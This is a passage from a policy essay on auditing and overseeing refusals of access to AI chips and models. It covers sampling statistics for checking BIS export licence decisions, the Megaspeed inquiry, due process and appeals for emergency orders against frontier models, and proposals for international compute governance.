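An auditor can check the error rate by reading a random sample of files. If 5 percent of decisions were wrong, the probability that 59 random files would all be sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. An auditor who reads 59 random files and finds no errors can therefore exclude an error rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. Excluding a rate of 1 percent or more takes 299 files. The required sample size barely depends on how many files exist, provided there are many more than the auditor reads. An auditor who wants to allow for one error and still exclude a rate of 5 percent must read 93 files.

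Commerce's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, has run a test of this kind on BIS. For the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), auditors sampled 76 of 17,801 approved applications for exports to China and found none that broke the regulations. They reported a margin of error of "plus or minus 0 percentage points", which is far too confident. The usual formula gives zero whenever a sample contains no errors, however small the sample. By the calculation above, 76 clean files exclude an error rate above about 3.9 percent, which leaves room for nearly 700 wrong approvals. (The auditors oversampled some groups, so this is approximate.)

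The auditors also mostly tested whether officials had followed the procedure. To verify names and addresses, they checked that BIS's enforcement staff had assigned each party a code. A complete but false application could pass that test, as Toshiba Machine's did in Japan. Because the auditors sampled only approvals, they could not have found a refusal based on an outdated address, like the university's.

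A file can also lack information that the decision depended on. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the departments reviewing applications had no easy access to BIS's reports on foreign buyers, and that the Department of Energy did not always know a report existed. Officials sometimes recommended refusal just to start the dispute procedure, because it would give them more information. An auditor could mistake those recommendations for judgments about the buyer.

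The Department of Defense also identified seven licences from which it said BIS had removed conditions the departments had already agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing this in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Defense officials discovered the changes only when they looked up old licences as precedents. An auditor should therefore compare the licence BIS issued with the terms the departments agreed on.

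### Wrong refusals leave few traces

If BIS wrongly approves a sale, an inspector may later find that the chips are missing. BIS made 1,786 checks on goods after shipment in fiscal 2025. But nobody checks later whether a refused buyer was honest. A university that was wrongly refused would buy other chips or do less research, and BIS's records wouldn't show either.

Even the checks on approved sales have gaps. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had selected in China and Hong Kong over five years. BIS never carried out 23 of them and left another 76 open past its own deadlines, half of those for more than a year. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. BIS had also failed to put Chinese parties from 13 unsatisfactory checks on its watch list. After the audit,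 it added them or opened investigative leads.

Officials have more to fear from a wrong approval than from a wrong refusal, because a wrong approval can end in a congressional hearing. In its annual report, BIS presents a low number of approvals as an achievement, contrasting 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025 with more than 2,100 under President Biden. The monthly average fell from about 44 to fewer than two, but BIS does not report how many companies applied. If many stopped applying because they expected a refusal, the fall exaggerates how much stricter BIS became.

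An auditor could look for wrong refusals by drawing a separate random sample of refused, returned and withdrawn applications, hiding the outcomes and asking a second official to decide the applications again. The auditor should also check the facts from scratch for some of the files. In the university's case, checking a current company register would reveal the mistake.

### Matched files

An auditor can test how much a decision depends on who makes it by sending the same files to two reviewers separately. The auditor then needs to compare how often the reviewers agree with how often they would agree by chance. If each reviewer approved 90 percent of files at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of them (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so an agency with that approval rate that reported 85 percent agreement would have shown very little consistency.

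An auditor can test for bias by giving different reviewers two versions of the same file that differ in one detail. Suppose the auditor does this with 200 files, with one version of each from a Malaysian university and the other from a Brazilian university. In 160 pairs, both versions get the same answer. In 30 pairs only the Brazilian version succeeds, and in ten only the Malaysian one does. If the country made no difference, the 40 split pairs should divide about evenly. A split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 450 tests, so the auditor would have strong evidence of bias.

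Malaysia and Brazil make a fair pair because BIS's November rule imposes the same licence requirement on both. A Dutch university would be a poor match because a difference in the decisions could come from the rule itself. The test works only for the part of the decision that officials base on the paperwork. An invented buyer has no intelligence file or inspection history, and an official who looks the buyer up may realise that the case is a test.

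### Comparing countries

An auditor can compare the outcomes of real applications without inventing buyers, but the applicants may differ in ways that affect approval. In a made-up example, officials approve 95 percent of small orders and 50 percent of large ones, whichever country they come from. A country whose buyers place a larger share of large orders would then have a lower overall approval rate, even though officials apply the same rates to every country.

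| Country | Small orders approved | Large orders approved | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 19 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 41% |
| Brazil | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 14% |

Malaysia's refusal rate is almost three times Brazil's, although officials treated similar orders identically. The auditor therefore has to compare orders of similar size, with the same type of buyer, chip and intended use. Once the cases are divided by several of these factors, some groups will have too few to compare. A general sample may also miss a small group altogether. If Malaysian universities made up 1 percent of all files, a random sample of 59 would have a 55 percent chance of containing none.

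Equal refusal rates can also hide bias. If Malaysian universities expect harsh treatment, only those with excellent applications may bother to apply. Officials could then hold them to a stricter standard than Brazilian ones and still refuse the same share. The auditor would need to ask distributors which orders they turned away without submitting an application.

An auditor can also use later inspections to compare how often approved buyers from different countries divert chips. If approved Malaysian buyers do so much less often than approved Brazilian ones, officials may be demanding more of Malaysians. But the Malaysian applicants may be more reliable on average, so the auditor should treat the difference as a reason to look at borderline cases.

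### The Megaspeed inquiry

An auditor also needs independence from the gatekeeper, clearance to read secret evidence, access to complete files, and permission to publish. None of the three main examiners of BIS has all four without limits.

| Examiner | Independence | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's inspector general | Works within Commerce, and the president can dismiss the holder | BIS's files and staff | Publishes reports, but removed details from the 2026 audit at BIS's request |
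| GAO | Works for Congress | Licence files, within limits set by statute | Publishes findings, but gives confidential details only to Congress |
| Congressional committee | Separate from the administration, but partisan | Licence and investigation information, on request | Needs a decision by the full committee to release confidential material |

The Megaspeed case is a current test of the third of these. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether chips were reaching China. According to the Commerce and Justice Departments' account, summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May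 2025 and inspected a Megaspeed site in June, and Justice then took the lead.

In August 2025 Nvidia asked the Commerce investigators on the Megaspeed case for a meeting. It told them that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had said it could, according to a Commerce official quoted in AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Unnamed sources say that the staff declined, that Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", and that Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) separates these claims from the confirmed ones. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and no charges were public by 1 December.

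It is normal for prosecutors to take over a criminal case, so the transfer alone does not show that Nvidia interfered. Knowing the order of events would help, because if the Justice Department's request for Commerce to pause came before Nvidia's approach in August, the approach cannot have caused it. In a joint statement on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce said they wanted to correct inaccurate information, but the public accounts still give no firm date for the pause.

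On 18 November, Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman, requested briefings, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. The next day, Democrats including Gregory Meeks asked Commerce for documents by 1 December. As the senior minority member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Meeks can invoke § 4820(h) without the majority's agreement. The provision should cover the records and emails that Nvidia sent to BIS, but it may not cover officials' messages to each other, because it refers to information that BIS "obtained".

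These requests followed newspaper reports in October and November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia's approach. The inspector general's June audit did not cover the case because it examined checks in China and Hong Kong. Sampling licence files would not have revealed the case either, since a paused investigation is not a licence decision. An auditor would need a separate list of investigations that BIS had opened, paused or transferred, with dates, reasons and any contact from the companies involved.

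### Audits of AI companies' decisions

Outsiders have even less evidence for judging an AI developer's decision to ban a user or reject an application. Anthropic compiles its own totals for bans and appeals. The audits that follow from ChatGPT's EU designation could check whether OpenAI gives reasons for the suspensions that the law covers. But neither those audits nor the ones promised in September's accord are clearly required to re-examine individual refusals from OpenAI's Daybreak or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Neither company is known to have published an outside audit of a random sample of its bans or refused applications.

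Even a small audit could be useful. If the higher estimate based on Anthropic's appeal figures is right, about 10.5 percent of its bans in early 2026 were mistakes. A random sample of 59 bans would then contain about six mistakes on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 700. The auditor would have to read some users' private conversations, under strict confidentiality, to judge whether each ban was justified. Most of the banned accounts in the sample would probably be spam, so the auditor should draw a second sample from banned paying customers, who are more likely to have built their work on the service.

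## How much process can an urgent security decision bear?

An audit of past refusals comes too late for most of the people in its sample. A hearing or a written statement of reasons could help them sooner, but officials who believe an attack is days away may want to give neither. They argue that process causes delay, exposes intelligence, teaches applicants how to pass the test and allows irreversible harm. Their critics reply that officials who decide hurriedly and in secret get facts wrong, favour insiders, punish opponents and cut off people who depend on a service.

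### Delay, secrets and lasting harm

Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but not refusing to hold one the following week. Officials can also do much of the technical work before a crisis. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that tests tied to a model's release could easily be rushed. She would rather assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. Officials with a recent assessment could spend the first day of an emergency checking what had changed since then.

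The need to protect an intelligence source seldom justifies withholding the whole allegation. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) relays a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If the report is right, officials may have had to conceal how they knew, but they could still have asked Anthropic to search its logs for the group. The jailbreak allegation needed even less secrecy, because a tester could repeat the method without knowing who found it.

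Irreversible harm is the most serious concern. As Hoefer points out, a government cannot "un-export" a capability once it has spread. That is plainly true of published weights. A developer can close an attacker's online account, but that does not recover the records the attacker has already stolen from a hospital.

A mistaken cut-off can also do lasting damage, including to security. After the June order, the British government began studying how losing access to American frontier models would affect the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). One concern was that even a brief interruption could leave British companies more vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks.

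### Mistakes, favours and grudges

The newsletter Interconnects warned that an executive branch with "minimal technical talent" would be judging model releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, considers this too small to assess models systematically. Anthropic took in $15 million roughly every two hours in August, based on Kahn's figure of $65 billion a year for its revenue rate that month.

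Even a biased party can point to a fact that others can check, as Anthropic did when it showed that it could not switch off models on the Pentagon's systems. This is a reason to give the developer a hearing, although officials could object that it has the most to lose and could use the hearing to explain the danger away.

Informal decisions also make favouritism easier. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* reports that Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, but the White House refused and Anthropic complied. It also cites Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. An informal decision is easier to defend in the first days of a new danger, when no rule exists, than after officials have had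 months to write one. Dean Ball, who briefly helped shape the Trump administration's AI policy, complained in a column carried by MEXC that the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

Process offers only limited protection against retaliation, because an official with a grudge can write down a respectable reason, but it does make the grudge easier to expose. Judge Lin could infer retaliation partly because the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before their public dispute.

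Users' dependence on a model is a weaker argument for hearings than it first appears, because no agency could hear hundreds of millions of users before suspending the model, and some of them could have arranged a substitute. These users need warning where possible and an alternative to use during the suspension.

### What an appeal costs

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted biology model, and 100 of them are dangerous. The developer's screen classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It refuses 95 dangerous applicants and admits five, but it also refuses 495 of the 9,900 harmless applicants. So 84 percent of the 590 people it refuses are harmless.

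Now suppose every refused applicant appeals, and the reviewer reverses 80 percent of the wrong refusals and 5 percent of the right ones. The appeals give access to 396 harmless applicants and an average of 4.75 dangerous ones. The number of dangerous applicants with access nearly doubles, from five to almost ten.

Whether the appeal is worthwhile depends on how much harm each of the roughly five extra dangerous applicants could do. If a wrongly refused applicant loses research worth $50,000, the appeal prevents losses of $19.8 million. It breaks even if the dangerous applicants would do an average of about $4.2 million of harm each ($19.8 million ÷ 4.75), counting those who would give up or get caught.

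| Average harm per dangerous applicant | Losses the appeal prevents | Harm the appeal adds | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $19.8 million | $0.5 million | Gain of $19.3 million |
| $4.2 million | $19.8 million | $20 million | About even |
| $20 million | $19.8 million | $95 million | Loss of about $75 million |
| $200 million | $19.8 million | $950 million | Loss of about $930 million |

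The appeal is probably worthwhile if the main danger is ordinary fraud, but if the danger is a biological weapon, even a small chance of a successful attack could outweigh the benefits of the appeal.

At the top of this range, though, the developer should not run the programme at all. The screen admits 9,405 harmless applicants, whose access is worth about $470 million, and five dangerous ones. If each dangerous user does more than about $94 million of harm, the total harm exceeds the benefit. A developer that rejects appeals because one more dangerous user would be a catastrophe therefore has to explain why it accepted the first five. If the harm per dangerous user is between $4.2 million and $94 million, the developer can consistently run the programme and refuse this appeal, because 16 percent of the people who fail the screen are dangerous, compared with 0.05 percent of those who pass.

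The break-even harm also depends on whether applicants learn to pass the test. If written reasons raised dangerous applicants' success on appeal from 5 to 20 percent, 19 of them would get in, and the break-even harm would fall to about $1 million. But some dangerous applicants might not appeal, to avoid a second look at their identity. If only half of them appealed, at the original 5 percent success rate, the break-even harm would double to about $8.3 million. A gatekeeper that withholds reasons for fear of gaming should therefore try to measure how much gaming occurs.

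### Dangerous, or more dangerous than the alternatives?

That calculation should include only the harm that access adds. A criminal who can get the same help from another model gains little from this one. Hoefer distinguishes a capability standard, under which the government restricts a model because it can do something dangerous, from an added-risk standard, under which the government first asks whether the model materially expands what an adversary could do with the tools already available.

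The choice of standard matters for Fable 5. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Proof of that would have greatly weakened the case for the June order under an added-risk standard. It would not have helped Anthropic under a capability standard, although an official applying that standard consistently would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 too.

A capability standard is easier to apply because the agency needs to test only one model. To measure added risk, it must also know what models around the world can already do. Hoefer expects agencies to favour the capability standard for this reason, which could cover almost every frontier model, since nearly all of them can do something sensitive.

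The added-risk standard can also fail if officials choose the wrong comparison. If each new model is 5 percent more dangerous than the last, no single step looks material, but after ten steps the danger has risen 63 percent. Two developers with equally dangerous models could each point to the other's as proof that their own added nothing. A better comparison is with what an adversary would still have, mostly open-weight models, if the government restricted every model it could.

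A government could sensibly choose which models to examine based on their dangerous capabilities, and which to restrict based on how much risk they add. Because releasing weights is permanent, it could reasonably restrict a release on weaker evidence of added risk. According to Hoefer, CAISI already tests models before release, but no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions.

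### Amodei's proposal and the case against licensing

A few days before the June order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. Amodei wanted the rules granting this power to include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

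The essay left open what that protection would be. In a framework released with it, Anthropic (2026) offered lawmakers several options. The agency might have to sue a developer instead of issuing its own orders. It could still impose temporary restrictions when a catastrophe was imminent, but these would end if a court did not uphold them. The agency might have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also be limited to acting on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk.

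Under that last limit, officials in the June dispute could not have acted on a business partner's demonstration alone. They would have needed the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation to support it. This requirement would make it harder to act on a grudge, but it could delay the response to a real emergency by days. It would also give evaluators great influence, and developers might look for lenient ones. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones.

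In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes a passage that extends the blocking power to training and internal use, subject to "a well-defined administrative process". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a Columbia professor told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation.

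Opponents of licensing doubt that safeguards would be enough. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that mandatory vetting would probably do little for security while harming innovation and competition. David Sacks predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content. China's security assessments for some public AI services are a better counterexample, because they can delay a launch.

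Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only it can easily meet. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps generic drugs off the market. Anthropic's framework would exempt developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The exemption would protect start-ups but only partly address the complaint, because larger challengers would still face the cost of complying.

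The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that officials would use pre-approval to punish companies they dislike, a particular danger for a product that can create speech. The Center for American Progress, on the left, sees a similar risk of retaliation in the current arrangements, which it calls licensing in all but name. Their fear is well founded, but defeating a licensing bill would not remove the danger, because the Commerce Department blocked two models without such a law. Congress would also have to limit the department's existing powers.

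In remarks carried by Encode, Toner suggested that it might be better for regulators to advise before a release than to have a veto. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, could have used early access to Mythos to help power companies and hospitals prepare. Regulators who can only advise have less power to abuse, but they cannot stop a developer that ignores their advice.

### Act first, then justify it

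In 1908 the US Supreme Court allowed Chicago officials to seize 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, though the owner could sue afterwards. Aviation law also lets officials act before a review, but it sets deadlines for the review. In an emergency, the FAA can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate with immediate effect. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same 48-hour and five-day limits, but petitions go to the Secretary who issued the order.

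ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from an American advocacy group, would let a senior official halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court took too long. The June order to Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, would have expired after three unless the government had gone to court.

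An expiry date protects people only if renewal takes some effort. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, because renewal requires little more than a signed notice. ARI's court test is much harder to make routine. A law would also have to stop officials from issuing a new order on the same facts whenever the old one expired.

A hearing soon after the order does not solve the problem of secret evidence. Since 1997, Britain has used security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, who read the secret file and argue for the affected person. Once they have read it, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person. In the Malaysian university's case, an advocate could see the partner's old address in the file and check a public company register, but could not ask the university about it. Britain's highest court ruled in 2009,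 in a case about terrorism suspects, that a person must learn enough of the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. Advocates suit a few important cases, such as an order against a whole model, better than hundreds of routine appeals. In a dispute over a model, they would need help from a security-cleared engineer.

Limiting access can be safer than choosing between full access and none. In the worked case, suppose applicants who won their appeals got only monitored access, and this cut the harm from dangerous users by 90 percent and the value to harmless ones by 20 percent. The break-even harm would rise from $4.2 million to about $33 million. A developer could also disable one function, limit the number of questions or stop accepting new accounts during an investigation.

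A partial restriction works only if the developer can apply it. The June order was written as a partial restriction but became a total shutdown because Anthropic could not check nationality. Commerce only later made the exception for trusted partners described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Before signing such an order, an official could call the developer and ask which restrictions its engineers can apply that day.

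## Who could oversee access for the whole world?

Expiry dates and quick reviews would be part of American law, and mostly American developers would use them. If BIS, Nvidia and a developer all turn the Malaysian university down, no international body will hear its complaint. A few public computing programmes come closest to neutral rationing, dividing scarce chips among applicants under published rules.

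### How public programmes choose

EuroHPC is an EU body that buys supercomputers and shares out time on them free of charge. Its board consists of the European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists more than 40 places whose researchers and companies may apply to use some of the machines. The list includes Tunisia but not Malaysia.

EuroHPC JU reviews larger requests more strictly. Under its *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), small firms and beginners get an answer within two working days, in order of arrival and without competing. Under its *Call for Proposals for Regular Access Mode* (2025), a committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals for large allocations. The board then approves the winners and publishes each of these decisions. Winners can wait up to four months for their computing time to start.

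AI research falls in between. In a 2024 call, EuroHPC JU (2024) had experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria, and a proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total. Those that passed got computing time in order of arrival until it ran out. A team could therefore be refused because its proposal scored too low or because it arrived too late, and only a low score gave the team something to dispute. Since 2025, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) has given EU-funded research projects priority and let them skip the evaluation, which leaves less time for everyone else.

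By November 2024 EuroHPC had awarded time to 289 projects across its AI call and its two calls for large projects. The country figures in *State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls* (Guerreiro, 2024) add up to 427 proposals, an acceptance rate of 68 percent. The true rate is higher if the 427 include proposals that experts were still reviewing. Italian teams won 73 of their 92 bids, or 79 percent, while teams from other countries won 64 percent. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance, but Italian teams may have asked for different things, so an auditor would have to compare similar proposals before suspecting favouritism.

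Each applicant to Britain's AI Research Resource scores up to five other applications, according to the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026). Anyone who misses the deadline or gives unjustified low scores automatically loses their own bid. On the route for innovators, UKRI also keeps reviewers and the people they score in separate pools, so nobody gains by marking down a direct competitor (*AIRR access*, 2025). One criterion is previous use of this kind of chip, which helps screen out people who would waste computing time but counts against teams that have never been able to get such chips.

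The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in 2024. An early call asked US-based researchers and educators for applications of no more than three pages. Applicants had to leave out anything proprietary because staff from several computing centres would read the applications. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that 27 of the projects got time on machines funded by the National Science Foundation and eight on the Department of Energy's. Acceptance rates for the American and British programmes are hard to find.

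IndiaAI, the Indian government's computing scheme, automatically approves verified users' requests for under 5,000 chip-hours without weighing their merits, and a committee decides larger requests every month. The university's 64 chips would use up 5,000 chip-hours in just over three days. IndiaAI's public table, *Number of Our Users*, has columns for each recipient's name, chips, supplier and subsidy, but none for refusals. By March 2026 the scheme had approved 190 projects, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

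The competition to build India's own models is much tougher. The government's press office, PIB, reported that 12 start-ups won from more than 500 proposals, an acceptance rate below 2.4 percent. An unnamed person told Outlook Business that the state pays all of the winners' computing costs, compared with 40 percent for other users (*Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*).

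A refused applicant has few options in these programmes. The British guidance and the Indian portal's instructions describe no way to appeal, although British applicants receive their reviewers' comments unedited. EuroHPC is an EU body, so its applicants can go to court. After EuroHPC rejected a grant proposal in August 2022, three members of the consortium asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. That case concerned research funding, but the same route should be open to a team refused computing time.

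Even within one country, people disagree about who should get AI chips. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, argues that allocating chips first come, first served favours institutions with staff who write proposals. He would give researchers working on languages and safety a basic allocation with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the chips on a few strong players. A world body would face the same disagreement, along with rivalry between countries.

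### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club built around the countries that make AI chips. O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. Members would apply common safety standards to frontier AI at home, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undercutting them, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

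A central organisation would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's inspectors and the other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software. Most states willing to accept the terms could join, and O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be one of them.

The proposal has no voting rule and no way to appeal decisions, though O'Keefe suggests that members may want procedures to restrain the most powerful among them. O'Keefe also compares an early version of the club to CoCom, where a single member could veto a sale. Being able to appeal would matter a lot, because expulsion punishes everyone in a country. If Malaysia joined and its government then failed an inspection, the university would lose its chips even if it had behaved well.

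O'Keefe also notes that a state might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. The club could avoid this by offering only things it can take back, such as subsidised access to models on American servers. But Anthropic's customers lost that kind of access in June, and the easier a benefit is for the club to withdraw, the less a poor country can rely on it.

### An inspection agency

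In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, for the most capable AI systems. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect any developer above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how the developer used a model.

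The IAEA's rules show how such an agency might work. Nearly every state belongs, and a board of 35 states takes most decisions by simple majority. If the board finds that it cannot verify that a country has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, it must give the country a reasonable chance to reassure the board. The standard inspection agreement lets the country take many other disputes to arbitration, but not this finding. The board can then report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

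Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would be missing from an AI agency's membership, as it is from the UN's and the IAEA's. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites anyway, under an arrangement that involves the United States. An AI agency could copy that arrangement, but Taiwan would then have no vote on rules for its most important industry.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the agency inspect governments instead of developers. The agency would certify that a country regulates AI properly, much as international bodies audit aviation safety, and members would restrict AI-related trade with countries that failed. Foreign inspectors would not have to enter private laboratories. However, a careful laboratory in a country that failed could fix the problem only by persuading its government to pass better laws.

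### Permission to train

Some draft treaties would also regulate training itself. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) would have national regulators license large training runs, within limits that an international body sets. A laboratory that was refused a licence could use whatever appeal its own country offers, but nobody in that country could raise the international limits.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published a stricter draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU requires notification, and monitor runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a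 monitored facility.

The university's 64 chips would therefore come under international monitoring even if it never trained a large model. If they were H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform 10²² operations in under five days and reach the ban's threshold in about 15 months. Under the same assumptions, the largest request that India approves automatically comes to about 7 × 10²¹ operations, just below the point where monitoring would start.

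The limits are this low because the drafters fear that a single hidden training run could be catastrophic. If so, an agency has to watch even fairly small clusters, because someone could link many of them together. Anyone who thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely will find the limits too strict, since thousands of laboratories with ordinary projects would have to admit inspectors.

### Sharing with poorer countries

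In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI to help countries that lack computing power, data and trained people. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion for the fund. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy 100,000 chips if the fund spent nothing on buildings, electricity or staff. Each of the EU's planned "gigafactories" would cost about as much and hold about as many chips.

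Money alone would not get the chips to Malaysia, because BIS would still have to license them. The fund would do better to buy machines in a country that can already import them and let researchers elsewhere use them remotely. BIS's November rule on remote use does not cover Malaysian customers, so it would not stop the university from using a cluster in Finland. EuroHPC could offer this immediately if its board opened some of its computing time to more countries. That would leave less time for European applicants, who already compete for it.

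A fund could also publish its criteria, explain its decisions and let a second panel hear appeals, because it would be allocating its own computing time and would rarely need secret intelligence.

| Proposal | Members | Who decides | What it could refuse or withdraw | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The US and its allies at first, then most states that accept the terms | Not specified | Chips, cloud computing and models, through members' export controls | None proposed |
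| Inspection agency on IAEA lines | Nearly all states | A board of 35, mostly by simple majority | A clean report and the agency's own assistance | A chance to reassure the board, but no arbitration over its main finding |
| Treaty limiting training | A coalition led by the US and China | In practice, both would have to agree | Training runs above the ceiling, and unmonitored clusters | For a laboratory, its national courts, if its own government issues the licences |
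| Shared computing fund | Donors and recipients | Not settled | Its own computing time | Could resemble a research funder's |

### What if the supplier ignores the ruling?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has already had this problem. In December 2022 its panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium broke trade rules and that national security did not excuse them. The US government rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs. A country that loses can normally appeal, but the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments.

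China challenged American controls on chip exports at the WTO in the same month. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO, and the WTO has not ruled. China has a huge market and still could not get a ruling, so Malaysia is unlikely to do better before a new body with fewer powers.

None of the four proposals solves this on its own. An agency could find that BIS had treated the university unfairly, but Nvidia would still need a licence from BIS. An American developer could also ignore the finding unless a national law made it binding. The shared fund is the least exposed because it could keep serving people on chips it already owned, but it would depend on Nvidia to replace them.

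A supplier is more likely to comply with oversight when it needs something from the other states involved. The UN Security Council accepted an Ombudsperson for its sanctions list after European courts threatened to stop enforcing the list. The United States relies on Dutch and Japanese companies for chipmaking machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for two types of ASML machine that Washington had been controlling, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead. Such states might restrain Washington if they formed a group that could retaliate together. Malaysia also has some leverage, since plants there package and test about 13 percent of the world's chips, by a widely quoted estimate. But closing those plants would put Malaysians out of work first.

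### The UN panel and the US-China talks

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts writes an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. A Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies and others once a year, starting in Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only non-military uses of AI.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue can read a licence file or order a supplier to sell anything. They also cannot easily discuss the hardest refusals, which governments usually justify by citing military uses. The panel could still ask chip makers, developers and licensing offices for figures on refusals by country. They would not have to supply the figures, but the panel could publish a list of those that declined. Malaysia could use the dialogue to raise a refusal in front of the governments responsible, an opportunity that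 a supplier group does not offer.

The talks between the United States and China have the opposite strengths. Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. These two governments could carry out a bargain on chips or training limits because they control much of what it would cover. An incident channel could also prevent a hasty cut-off if one side used it to explain a suspicious event before the other reacted.

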